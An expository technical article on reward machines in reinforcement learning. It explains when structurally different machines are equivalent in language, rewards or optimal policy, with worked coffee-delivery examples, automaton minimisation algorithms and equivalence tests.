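# When structurally different reward machines are equivalent: language, reward and optimal policy

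## What a reward machine is and when two count as the same

A reward machine is a small state diagram that specifies what earns an artificial agent its rewards. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The diagram reads a record of events in the agent's surroundings, such as "picked up coffee" or "reached the office", and outputs a reward after each one. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea under that name. *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) extends it by generating reward machines for teams of agents from a logical description of the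 team's goal.

Two people who draw a reward machine for the same task will often draw different diagrams. One may have more states than the other, or give rewards at different moments. Whether the difference matters depends on what the machine is for. Someone who wants to know which sequences of events count as success can ignore differences that matter to someone who needs the exact rewards. An agent may also behave identically under two machines that give quite different rewards.

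### Decision processes and rewards that depend on history

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function r(s, a, s′) that assigns a number to each such transition. Below, "environment" means an MDP without its reward function. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent picks action a in state s.

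Later rewards usually count for less, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. A run with rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … has the discounted return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. All the examples that follow use γ = 0.9, so a reward of 1 adds 1 to the return at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third.

The Markov assumption is that the current state holds everything relevant, so neither the next state nor the reward depends on how the agent got there. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove objected in the 1990s that this is often wrong, particularly for rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) give the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet had it. If the state records only current requests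 and deliveries, that reward cannot be written as a function of the state. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006) describe a health-care robot that should earn a reward for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, which also depends on what happens over a stretch of time.

The usual fix is to enlarge the state until it contains enough of the past to determine the reward. Thiébaux and colleagues point out that one extra bit, recording whether a goal has already been true, is enough to reward an agent only the first time it reaches that goal. They also state that if an enlarged process keeps the original dynamics and gives the right reward along every feasible history, any policy for it corresponds to a history-dependent policy in the original with the same value. Ordinary planning methods therefore work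 on the enlarged process. However, choosing the extra memory by hand is hard, and every addition makes the process bigger. A reward machine is a systematic way of writing that memory down.

### Labels, traces and automata

Environment states are usually too detailed for the purpose: a delivery task depends on whether the agent has coffee, hardly ever on which floor tile it crossed. A labelling function L therefore assigns to each step (s, a, s′) a label, a symbol for the high-level event that occurs at that step. The running example has four labels:

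- c: the agent picks up coffee
- o: the agent arrives at the office
- d: the agent steps on a decoration
- n: nothing of note happens

In most papers, a label is a set of propositions, so several events can happen at once. Using one symbol per step is just as general, because each possible set can be treated as a single symbol.

A trace is a finite sequence of labels, for example n c n o. (Some papers use the word for the label sequence together with the rewards it earned.)

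A deterministic finite automaton reads the traces. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the start, and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each combination of current state and label. If some states are marked "accepting", the automaton accepts every trace that ends in one of them and rejects the rest. The set of accepted traces is the automaton's language. For example, an automaton for "coffee, then office" accepts every trace in which some c comes before some o.

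A reward machine replaces that single yes or no with a number at every step. Automata theory has an older name for such a device, the Mealy machine, an automaton that outputs a value on each transition. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) uses exactly this description, with rewards as the outputs. Written out, in the form that Varricchione and colleagues use, a reward machine consists of

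- a finite set U of machine states, one of them the initial state;
- a finite set Σ of labels;
- a transition function δ: U × Σ → U, which gives the next machine state;
- a reward function ρ: U × Σ → ℝ, which gives the reward for reading a label in a machine state.

The term "machine state" distinguishes these from the states of the environment. In *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides, Alechina and Logan describe machine states as steps or phases of a task. This is a good intuition for machines that a person designed, but it can mislead for machines that an algorithm inferred, because their states may not correspond to any phase a person would recognise.

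### The coffee machine

The base machine for all later comparisons encodes a simplified version of an office-delivery task in the 2018 paper. Its three machine states are u0 (no coffee), u1 (coffee in hand) and u2 (done). Each cell in the table gives the next machine state and the reward.

| Machine state | c | o | d | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0, no coffee | u1, 0 | u0, 0 | u0, 0 | u0, 0 |
| u1, coffee in hand | u1, 0 | **u2, 1** | u1, 0 | u1, 0 |
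| u2, done | u2, 0 | u2, 0 | u2, 0 | u2, 0 |

Only two transitions change the machine state, and only one of them pays. Everything else is a self-loop with reward 0.

On the trace n c n o, the machine passes through u0, u0, u1, u1, u2 and outputs rewards of 0, 0, 0, 1. The discounted return is 0.9³ = 0.729.

On the label sequence o c o, the agent visits the office empty-handed, fetches coffee and comes back. The machine passes through u0, u0, u1, u2 and outputs rewards 0, 0, 1, for a return of 0.81. The label o gives reward 0 the first time, when the machine is in u0, and 1 the second time, when it is in u1, so no rule based on the current label alone could produce these rewards.

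On the sequence c d o c o, the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Stepping on the decoration has no effect (the base machine treats d and n alike everywhere), and the second delivery earns nothing because no transition leads out of u2.

Marking u2 as accepting and deleting the rewards leaves the automaton for "coffee, then office". Alechina and Logan convert an automaton into a reward machine by assigning a reward of 1 to the transition into an accepting final state, 0 to transitions into states that are not final, and a penalty, possibly minus infinity, to a transition into a final state that means failure. Their method turns the coffee automaton, which has no failure state, back into the base machine.

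Definitions of a reward machine vary, and the choice of definition affects how many states a machine needs. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, reserve the plain term for a machine that outputs a whole reward function in each machine state, and call the version with numbers on transitions a "simple" reward machine. They note that, for machines that output only numbers, putting the number on the transition sometimes takes fewer states than putting it on the state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) instead attaches each reward to a pair of machine states, the one before and the one after, so two labels that lead from one machine state to the same successor must give the same reward. In the form used here, a machine that gives 1 for every o and 0 for anything else needs only one state. With rewards on pairs of states, the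 same task needs at least two, and two are enough if the machine switches between them on every o.

Finite memory also limits what these machines can express. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine can tell histories apart only by properties that regular expressions can describe. It can express sequences, loops and conditions, but not a reward that depends on how many times the agent has ever visited a place, because that count has no upper bound and the machine has a finite number of states.

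### Why the reward becomes Markovian in the product

A reward machine runs alongside the environment. Together they form the product, a decision process whose states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. When the agent takes action a in (s, u), the environment moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). This step produces the label L(s, a, s′), the machine moves to u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and the agent receives the reward ρ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

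The reward in this process depends on s, a, s′ and u, all of which belong to the current step, so the past can affect it only through u, which is part of the state. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) states this in probabilistic terms: given the current machine state and label, the reward is independent of all earlier machine states and labels. Two histories that end in the same machine state therefore earn the same rewards from then on if the same labels follow. Toro Icarte and colleagues add that a policy for the product achieves the same expected return as it does in the original environment with the machine attached, so any standard learning algorithm for MDPs applies.

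A corridor of three cells shows what the agent gains. It has a coffee station at the left end, a hall in the middle and an office at the right end. The agent starts in the hall, where it can go left or right. From either end, it can only return to the hall. Entering the station produces c, entering the office produces o, and entering the hall produces n.

An agent whose policy looks only at the cell is in trouble. If it always goes left from the hall, it never reaches the office, and if it always goes right, it never has coffee. Both policies earn 0. It can do better by randomising. If it goes left with probability q each time, its expected return under the base machine works out as

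q(1 − q)γ² / (1 − γ² + q(1 − q)γ⁴),

which is largest at q = ½, where it comes to about 0.57. In the product the problem disappears. The policy "left in (hall, u0), right in (hall, u1)" produces the trace c n o and a return of 0.81, the best possible. The product has nine pairs on paper. The agent can reach seven of them, since it cannot stand at the coffee station with the machine in u0, nor in the office with the machine in u1.

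### Six ways of being the same

The 2018 and 2020 papers give different reward machines for the same coffee task, in which the agent must not break decorations. The 2018 machine has four states: no coffee, coffee in hand, done, and decoration broken. The last two are dead ends that give a reward of 0 forever. The 2020 machine keeps only the first two as ordinary states and sends both success and breakage to a terminal state that ends the episode. The two dead ends in the 2018 machine can't be told apart by the rewards from then on, but they record different outcomes, so a user who wants the machine to report success has to keep them separate.

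A second difference is that the 2018 machine gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent reaches the office with coffee, while the later machine gives it only if the agent is not also on a decoration. Their rewards can therefore differ on a label that contains both the office and decoration events. That label never occurs in the office grid, because each event has its own location, so this difference doesn't affect rewards there.

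"The same machine" can accordingly mean at least six things.

- Two machines are isomorphic if renaming the machine states of one turns it into the other.
- Two automata with marked accepting states are language-equivalent if they accept exactly the same traces.
- Two machines are reward-equivalent if they output the same reward sequence on every possible trace.
- They are reward-equivalent on attainable traces if they output the same rewards on every trace that some run of a given environment can produce with positive probability.
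- They are policy-equivalent in every environment if they make the same policies optimal wherever one attaches them.
- They are policy-equivalent in one environment if they make the same policies optimal there, whatever happens elsewhere.

Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, call two machines isomorphic when a one-to-one matching of their states preserves the start state and all the transitions, regardless of rewards. The first item on the list is stricter because it also requires the rewards to match. The policy relations must compare what the agents do after each history, because a policy on the product refers to machine states, which two different machines need not share.

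The corridor example shows that two of the relations differ. The trace c o cannot occur in the corridor, because the agent must cross the hall between the station and the office. A machine that gives a reward of 2 for an o directly after the first c, and otherwise agrees with the base machine, is not reward-equivalent to it, but the two give the same rewards on every run in the corridor.

### What a learner gets to see

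Equivalence matters most when algorithms infer a reward machine from data, as they increasingly do, because the data never include the machine's diagram. For machines that engineers write by hand, it is mostly a matter of tidiness. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) surveys what earlier inference methods assume. A few let the learner observe the current machine state, while others give it the rewards or an oracle that answers questions about the machine. Each kind of data is consistent with a different set of candidate machines.

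*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) infers a reward machine from labels and rewards. The agent acts on a hypothesis machine and compares the rewards it receives with those the machine predicts. When they conflict, the algorithm stores the trace and infers a new machine, with as few states as possible, that fits all the stored traces. Only a conflict in rewards triggers a revision, so the algorithm cannot distinguish two machines that predict the same rewards on every trace the environment permits, however much experience the agent gathers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they say that they assume a unique correct machine to keep the exposition clear and that the algorithm also works without this assumption.

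When rewards are noisy, the learner needs to match only their expected values. In a mining task that Corazza and colleagues use, the price of ore fluctuates, so the same trace earns slightly different rewards on different days. They prove that two machines induce the same optimal policy if their expected rewards are equal at every step of every label sequence, and their algorithm tries to learn only a machine that is correct in expectation.

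Behaviour alone gives the learner the least information. In the 2025 work of Shehab and colleagues, the learner sees no rewards, only which actions an optimal agent takes after each sequence of labels. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) remove the labels too, so the learner sees only sequences of environment states and the agent's choices. They call this problem ill-posed because several reward machines could make the same policy optimal. They therefore aim to recover any machine that yields the same optimal behaviour in the given environment, preferably one with the fewest states.

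## Machines that accept the same traces

If all that matters about a task is which traces count as success, the relation to check is language equivalence, which does not depend on the size of the rewards. A machine that gives 5 for delivering coffee and one that gives 1 are equivalent in this sense because they accept the same traces as successful deliveries.

Language equivalence has practical uses in reinforcement learning. In *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) train a single policy to carry out many tasks, each given to it as an automaton. Many automata encode the same task, so the policy could treat one task as several. To prevent this, they reduce each automaton to a standard smallest form and train a neural network to turn automata into vectors so that two automata for the same task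 get the same vector. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses automata that recognise a cause described by a logical formula. Here too, many automata accept the same traces, so the paper works with the smallest number of states among them.

Both approaches rely on a smallest automaton that depends only on the task. A theorem from the 1950s guarantees that it exists.

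### When two prefixes are interchangeable

Let L be the set of traces that count as success. A prefix is the sequence of labels read so far, and a continuation is the sequence still to come (either may be empty). A continuation z separates two prefixes x and y if exactly one of the traces xz and yz is in L. The Myhill–Nerode relation holds between two prefixes if no continuation separates them. It sorts all prefixes into classes, and the same continuations lead to success from every prefix in a class.

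The coffee task has three classes.

| Class | Example prefix | Accepted if nothing follows? | Accepted if o follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | n o | no | no |
| Coffee, not delivered | c n | no | yes |
| Delivered | c o | yes | yes |

The empty continuation separates "delivered" from the other two classes, and the continuation o separates those two from each other. No continuation separates two prefixes in the same class. The agent still needs a c and a later o if it has no coffee, but only an o if it has coffee. After a delivery, any continuation is accepted.

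The Myhill–Nerode theorem states that some deterministic finite automaton accepts L if and only if the relation has finitely many classes. The smallest such automaton then has exactly one state per class.

For one direction, suppose an automaton with k states accepts L. If two prefixes lead to the same state, the automaton ends in the same state after any continuation, so no continuation can separate them. Prefixes from different classes must therefore lead to different states, so there are at most k classes.

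The other direction builds an automaton from the classes. Each class is a state, and the class of the empty trace is the start state. Reading label a in the class of x leads to the class of xa, and a class is accepting if its members are in L. This works only if the next class is the same whichever member x is chosen. MacIver's *The Myhill–Nerode theorem and the Minimal Deterministic Automaton* gives a short proof that it is. If some continuation t separated xa from ya, then a followed by t would separate x from y. So if x and y are in the same class, xa and ya are too. After reading x, the automaton is in the class of x, so it accepts exactly the traces in L.

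The theorem also shows when no finite automaton can accept a language. An example is the language of the task "visit the office exactly as many times as you pick up coffee". The prefixes c, c c, c c c and so on all belong to different classes, because a continuation of i visits to the office completes only the prefix with i pickups. The language therefore has infinitely many classes, and no finite automaton accepts it. Reward machines have the same limit, so they cannot keep an unbounded count.

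### Why there is only one smallest automaton

It remains to show that any two automata for L with the fewest possible states have the same transitions. Take any deterministic automaton for L and delete the states that no trace can reach. Then map each remaining state to the class of the prefixes that lead to it, which is a single class by the first half of the proof. The map takes the start state to the start class and accepting states to accepting classes. Following a label and then applying the map gives the same class as applying the map and then following the label.

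MacIver calls such a map a reduction. Every automaton for L has a reduction onto the automaton built from the classes. If an automaton has only as many states as there are classes, the reduction is one to one, so the two automata are isomorphic.

Deterministic automata for the same task can therefore differ in only two ways, apart from the names of their states. They may contain states that no trace can reach, and they may use several states for a class when one is enough.

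The proof also shows that each state of the minimal automaton represents what remains to be done. Berstel, Boasson and colleagues (2010), in *Minimization of Automata*, call the set of continuations accepted from a state its future. An automaton whose states are all reachable is minimal when no two of them have the same future. Yalcinkaya and colleagues use this idea while the agent is acting. After every label, they move the start state forward, discard unreachable states and minimise again, so that the policy's input is always the remaining task. In the coffee task, the automaton starts with three states. It has two states, for "reach the office", after the agent picks up coffee, and a single accepting state after the delivery.

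### Finding it by partition refinement

The classes contain infinitely many prefixes, so nobody can compute them by listing their members. Partition refinement instead works on the states of an existing automaton. It starts by assuming that as many states as possible are equivalent, and separates states only when it finds that they differ. Edward Moore's 1956 version works as follows.

1. Delete every state that no trace can reach.
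2. Put the accepting states in one block and all other states in another.
3. For each state, note its current block and the block to which each label leads.
4. Split the blocks so that two states stay together only if their notes match.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a round splits nothing.
6. Turn each remaining block into a single state.

For example, we can split the state u1 of the coffee automaton into two copies, u1a and u1b, with the label n moving the machine from one to the other. The accepting state is still u2. The table gives the next state for each label.

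| State | c | o | d | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | u1a | u0 | u0 | u0 |
| u1a | u1a | u2 | u1a | u1b |
| u1b | u1b | u2 | u1b | u1a |
| u2 | u2 | u2 | u2 | u2 |

The two copies track whether the number of uneventful steps since the pickup is even or odd, which doesn't affect whether the coffee reaches the office.

The starting blocks are {u0, u1a, u1b} and {u2}. In the first round, the label o leads from u1a and u1b into {u2}, but from u0 it leads back into the large block, so u0 splits off. This leaves {u0}, {u1a, u1b} and {u2}. In the second round, o still leads from both copies into {u2}, and c, d and n lead from both into {u1a, u1b}. The label n swaps the copies, but this doesn't separate them because they are in the same block. No block splits, so the algorithm stops. The four states are reduced to three, which correspond to "no coffee yet", "coffee, not delivered" and "delivered".

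The algorithm can stop as soon as a round splits no blocks. Berstel and colleagues show that, after h rounds, two states share a block exactly when no continuation of at most h labels separates them. A longer continuation is one label followed by a shorter continuation, which is what step 3 uses its notes to check. So if continuations one label longer don't separate any more states, even longer ones won't either.

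The same fact bounds the running time. Suppose the automaton has n states and k labels. The partition starts with two blocks and can have at most n, and every successful round adds at least one, so there are at most n − 2 successful rounds. With an efficient sorting method, each round takes time proportional to kn, so the worst case is proportional to kn². For example, the eleven-state chain that accepts every trace of at least ten labels needs all n − 2 = 9 successful rounds, because each round splits off only one state from the end. Such cases are rare. For automata drawn uniformly from all complete automata with n states and a fixed set of labels, the average time grows only as n log log n, a result by Julien David that Berstel and colleagues report.

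Moore's algorithm wastes effort because it looks at every state again in every round. John Hopcroft's version from 1971 keeps a waiting list of pairs, each consisting of a block W and a label a. It takes a pair off the list and splits every block in which a leads from some states into W and from others elsewhere. Whenever a block splits, the new parts may in turn cause further splits, so they have to go on the list. The trick is that usually only the smaller part has to. If the algorithm has already checked which states lead into the whole block, then knowing which of them lead into one part also settles which lead into the other. (If the whole block was still waiting, both parts replace it.)

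Each time a state returns to the list for a given label, its set is therefore at most half as large as the last set containing it that the algorithm processed for that label. This can happen only about log₂ n times for each state and label, so the worst-case time is proportional to kn log n. For 1,000 states, n² is a million and n log₂ n is about ten thousand.

The algorithm with the better worst case isn't necessarily faster in practice. In the experiments of *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009), Moore's algorithm appeared to do better than Hopcroft's on average. Heemstra, Martens and Wijs (2025), in *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking*, tested four methods on graphics processors. In their implementation, the method with the best theoretical running time needs n⁶ processors for an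 automaton with n states, or a trillion for 100 states. Partition refinement performed better despite its worse theoretical running time. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains teams of agents on tasks written as automata, uses a simple parallel form of partition refinement to minimise those automata.

The same procedure also minimises machines that output rewards, but with a different first split. It assumes that every trace is possible, so a smaller automaton may suffice in an environment where some traces cannot occur.

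### Testing two automata by running them in parallel

Since the minimal automaton is unique, one way to compare two automata is to minimise both and check whether the results are isomorphic. A more direct way is to feed both the same labels and track the pair of states they are in.

The test begins with the pair of start states. For each pair it finds, it follows every label in both automata and records the resulting pair if it is new. If it reaches a pair in which one state is accepting and the other isn't, the automata are not equivalent, and the labels that led there form a separating trace. If it runs out of new pairs first, the automata are equivalent. Almeida, Moreira and Reis (2009) prove this test correct in *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages*. It works because the pairs it can reach are exactly the pairs of states the automata can be in after reading the same trace. Automata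 with m and n states have at most mn pairs, so the test always ends.

The test runs the three-state coffee automaton alongside the four-state version and reaches four of the twelve possible state pairs: (u0, u0), (u1, u1a), (u1, u1b) and (u2, u2). The states in each pair are either both accepting or both non-accepting, so the automata accept the same traces.

Suppose the four-state version mistakenly sends o in u1b back to u1b instead of to u2. The label o then leads from the pair (u1, u1b) to (u2, u1b), where only the first state is accepting, so the trace c n o separates the two machines. An optimal agent produces this trace in the corridor from the previous section, so the faulty automaton would reject a perfect delivery there. Checking only the shorter trace c o would not reveal the mistake.

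When no pair disagrees, the pairs form a bisimulation. This is a matching that includes the two start states and agrees on acceptance, and in which following the same label from two matched states always leads to another matched pair. Yalcinkaya and colleagues define sameness of tasks this way, but their automata can also mark a state as a final failure, and matched states must agree on that too. The failure mark distinguishes a task that has failed permanently from one that is not yet finished.

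Hopcroft and Richard Karp found a faster version of the test in 1971. It merges the groups of two states as soon as they appear as a pair, and skips any later pair whose states already share a group. Skipping is safe because if p is equivalent to q and q to r, then p is equivalent to r. Each merger reduces the number of groups by one, so there are at most m + n − 1 mergers, and the running time is almost proportional to k(m + n). Almeida and colleagues add a check that stops at the first disagreement, which saves a lot of time on random automata because they are very rarely equivalent.

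*Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2011) gives two upper bounds on the length of the shortest separating trace. The parallel run yields a bound of mn − 1 labels, because a shortest route to a disagreement never visits the same pair twice. Partition refinement yields a much smaller bound when applied to the two automata as a single diagram with m + n states. Refinement starts with two blocks and ends with at most m + n, so at most m + n − 2 rounds can split a block. If the two start states end up in different blocks, some trace of at most m + n − 2 labels separates them.

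This bound cannot be improved in general. A two-state automaton can accept exactly the traces of odd length, and a three-state automaton can accept exactly those whose length leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Both reject the empty trace, accept traces of length 1 and reject traces of length 2. They first disagree at length 3, which equals the bound, 2 + 3 − 2.

For the three-state and four-state coffee automata, the bound is five labels. A tester who knew the numbers of states but could not see the diagrams could determine whether the automata accept the same traces by trying all 1,365 traces of up to five labels. But without a limit on the number of states, no finite set of traces is enough, because a larger automaton can always differ on a longer trace.

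### Where uniqueness ends

All of these results depend on determinism. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same label, and it accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. It can therefore need far fewer states than a deterministic automaton that accepts the same traces. For example, a nondeterministic automaton needs only eleven states to accept exactly the traces whose tenth label from the end is c. It stays in the first state until some c, treats that c as the tenth label from the end, and then counts the remaining nine. A deterministic automaton must record which of the last ten labels were c, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

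When automata can be nondeterministic, the smallest one for a language need not be unique. Berstel and colleagues illustrate this with traces that end in a given label c. One two-state automaton for this language is deterministic and records whether the latest label was c. Another stays in its start state on every label, but on a c it may instead move to an accepting state with no outgoing transitions. For any trace that ends in c, the run that makes this move on the last label accepts. No one-state automaton accepts exactly these traces, so both automata are as small as possible, but renaming the states of one cannot produce the other.

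The proof of uniqueness fails at the map from states to classes. In a deterministic automaton, the future of a reachable state is the set of all continuations that complete some particular prefix. In the looping automaton, the accepting state's future contains only the empty continuation. No prefix has this future, because after any prefix the agent could still continue and finish with another c. Berstel and colleagues report that uniqueness holds again if every state's future must match that of some prefix.

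Computation is also harder with nondeterministic automata. Minimising one is NP-hard even with only one label, and Almeida and colleagues note that testing two for equivalence is PSPACE-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for either problem. The shortest trace that separates two such automata can be exponentially long in the number of states, according to Demaine and colleagues.

### Infinite traces and the cost of guessing

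Reward machines are deterministic by definition, but nondeterministic automata are still used for tasks that never end, such as "keep visiting the office forever". The usual tool for these tasks is a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite traces and accepts a trace if some run on it uses accepting transitions infinitely often. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every task that nondeterministic ones can, so researchers often use the nondeterministic kind.

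In the product with the environment, something then has to choose the automaton's next state. The standard solution is to let the agent choose, so that each action selects both a move in the environment and a transition in the automaton. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two resulting probabilities. The semantic probability is the highest probability with which an agent can produce a trace in the language. The syntactic probability is the highest probability with which it can produce an accepting run of the product. The user cares about the semantic probability, but a planner or learner working on the product maximises the syntactic one. The two are always equal when the automaton is deterministic, but the syntactic probability can be lower when it is nondeterministic.

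Their example uses an environment that flips a fair coin forever and emits the label a or b accordingly. The agent has no influence over it. Compare two automata:

- The first has a single state and accepts every infinite trace.
- The second requires a prediction of the next label at every step. A correct prediction uses an accepting transition and leads to the next prediction, while a wrong one ends the run in failure.

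The second automaton also accepts every infinite trace. For any trace, some run predicts every label correctly, and acceptance requires only one accepting run. The two automata therefore have the same language, and the semantic probability is 1 for both.

In the product, the agent has to make each prediction before the coin lands. It gets the first k predictions right with probability 1/2ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows. The syntactic probability is therefore 0 with the second automaton, while it is 1 with the first. A learning algorithm that used the second automaton would classify the task as impossible, even though the agent cannot fail it.

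The loss can also be partial. Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova (2022), in *On Good-for-MDPs Automata*, give an automaton that accepts only two traces, "a forever" and "a once, then b forever", and the agent has to commit to one at the start. In their environment every run produces one of the two, so the semantic probability is 1, but the agent's best guess is right only two thirds of the time.

Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if the two probabilities are equal in every finite MDP. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) describes the idea as a game between a player and nature, in which the automaton's choices must never prevent the player from maximising the probability of an accepting run. Deterministic automata meet this condition, and so do many nondeterministic ones, because some guesses can be delayed. For example, suppose the task is "see a infinitely often, or see b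 infinitely often", and the automaton must at some point commit to watching for one of the two labels. An opponent could wait for the commitment and then produce only the other label. In a finite MDP, however, each run eventually settles, with probability 1, into a part of the environment that it never leaves. The agent can delay the commitment until then and pick a label that keeps coming up.

Nondeterministic automata with the same language are not always safe replacements for each other. Hahn and colleagues prove that replacement is safe under a stricter relation called simulation. One automaton simulates another if it can match each of the other's transitions as it happens, without information about later labels, and produce an accepting run whenever the other does. If the two also have the same language and the simulated automaton is good for MDPs, the simulating one is too. The predicting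 automaton does not simulate the one-state automaton, because matching it would require knowing in advance how the coin will land.

Schewe and colleagues prove that checking whether an automaton is good for MDPs is PSPACE-hard, and they give a procedure that takes exponential time. Finding the smallest such automaton is also PSPACE-hard, so Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025), in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, aim for smaller automata, not necessarily the smallest. The sizes they report show how much this differs from the deterministic case. For one benchmark formula, their reduction method left 1,024 or 514 states, depending on the tool that built the original automaton, while a construction designed for that type of formula needed only 11.

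## Machines that pay the same rewards on every trace

Two machines are reward equivalent if they output the same reward at every step of every trace, whereas language equivalence compares only the traces they accept. Most of the theory of minimal automata applies to reward equivalence with small changes. However, the states that can be merged under reward equivalence may differ from those that can be merged under language equivalence, so the number of states a task needs can differ too.

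### Interchangeable prefixes, with rewards

A continuation now separates two prefixes if it yields a different reward sequence after one than after the other. Two prefixes are interchangeable if no continuation separates them. In the coffee task, the continuation o separates n from c because it yields 0 after n and 1 after c. No continuation separates c from c n, so those two prefixes are interchangeable.

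*Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (Frohme, 2019) and *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) use a shorter test. Let P(w) be the last reward the machine outputs on the trace w. Prefixes x and y are interchangeable if P(xz) = P(yz) for every continuation z. Comparing last rewards is enough because each earlier reward is the last reward of some shorter continuation.

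Both works let z be empty, but the number of states comes out right only if z has at least one label. After c o the last reward is 1, and after c o n it is 0, yet the base machine is in u2 both times and pays nothing from then on. If the empty continuation counted, these two prefixes would belong to different classes and the coffee task would have four classes instead of three. (Four is the number of states a machine needs if it attaches each reward to the state it enters, because it must then keep "just delivered" apart from "delivered earlier".)

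The classes form a machine, as they did for automata, except that reading label a in the class of x now also gives the reward P(xa). This reward is the same for every member of the class because a is a one-label continuation. The uniqueness proof also carries over, so the minimal reward machine is unique apart from the names of its states.

No experiment on the rewards can therefore reveal a redundant state. Frohme's example is a drinks machine with a water tank, a pod compartment and a button. Its diagram has seven states, but two always respond alike, so a learning algorithm finds only six. In *Online Learning of non-Markovian Reward Models*, Rens, Raskin and colleagues learn reward machines with Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, which queries the rewards that particular label sequences earn. The number of queries it needs grows polynomially with the size of the minimal machine, so redundant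 states in the designer's diagram do not increase the bound.

### A different first split

Partition refinement for automata starts by separating accepting states from the rest. For a reward machine, it starts by grouping machine states that give the same reward for each label. The later rounds are the same as for automata.

In the base machine, u0 and u2 give reward 0 for every label, while u1 gives reward 1 for o, so the starting blocks are {u0, u2} and {u1}. In the first round, c leads from u0 to u1 but from u2 back to u2, so u0 and u2 separate and all three states remain. The automaton for the same task starts with {u0, u1} and {u2}, which separates the unfinished states from the finished one. The reward machine's starting blocks separate u1, where the next label may earn a nonzero reward, from u0 and u2, where it can't.

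Hopcroft's faster version of the algorithm needs only a small change for reward machines. As Berstel and colleagues describe it, the waiting list begins with the smaller of the two starting blocks. A reward machine may have more than two starting blocks, so the list begins with all of them except the largest. The worst-case time is still proportional to kn log n for n states and k labels.

Testing two machines against each other also works as before, except that the parallel run compares the rewards for each label instead of acceptance. If no pair of states reached in the run disagrees, the pairs again form a bisimulation, which is how *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021) characterises equivalent Mealy machines. If machines with m and n states disagree, they do so on some trace of at most m + n − 1 labels. This is one more than for automata, because the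 first split of the states requires reading one label.

Xu and colleagues reduce reward equivalence to language equivalence. They convert each reward machine into an automaton that reads pairs of a label and a reward. The conversion adds one rejecting state, which the automaton enters when a reward differs from the machine's output and then never leaves. Two machines are reward-equivalent exactly when their automata accept the same sequences of pairs.

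### "Done" and "failed"

Such a conversion is necessary because a machine's rewards are separate from the language of its accepting states. For example, in a variant of the coffee task, stepping on a decoration before the delivery, with or without coffee, leads to a permanent failure state u3.

| Machine state | c | o | d | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0, no coffee | u1, 0 | u0, 0 | u3, 0 | u0, 0 |
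| u1, coffee in hand | u1, 0 | **u2, 1** | u3, 0 | u1, 0 |
| u2, done | u2, 0 | u2, 0 | u2, 0 | u2, 0 |
| u3, failed | u3, 0 | u3, 0 | u3, 0 | u3, 0 |

Refinement gives different results depending on whether it starts from the accepting state u2 or from the rewards.

| | From the accepting state | From the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {u2}, {u0, u1, u3} | {u1}, {u0, u2, u3} |
| Round 1 | {u2}, {u1}, {u0, u3} | {u1}, {u0}, {u2, u3} |
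| Round 2 | {u2}, {u1}, {u0}, {u3} | no change |

The automaton needs four states, but the reward machine needs only three because it can merge "done" and "failed", which both give a reward of 0 forever. No choice of accepting states can make the three-state machine accept exactly the successful traces, because c o and c d both end in the merged state and so are either both accepted or both rejected.

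The merged machine still outputs different rewards on the way to the merged state: 0, 1 on c o and 0, 0 on c d. An observer can therefore tell a success from a failure using the past rewards, but not using the current machine state alone.

Conversely, machines with the same language can give different rewards, such as 1 or 2 for the delivery, and different rewards can require extra states. Rens and colleagues use a treasure hunt in which the agent finds a map, then buys equipment or hires a guide, reaches the treasure and sells it. The reward for reaching the treasure is 80 with equipment and 95 with a guide. Their machine needs separate states for the two cases, although an automaton that only checks whether the agent completes the hunt could use the same state for both.

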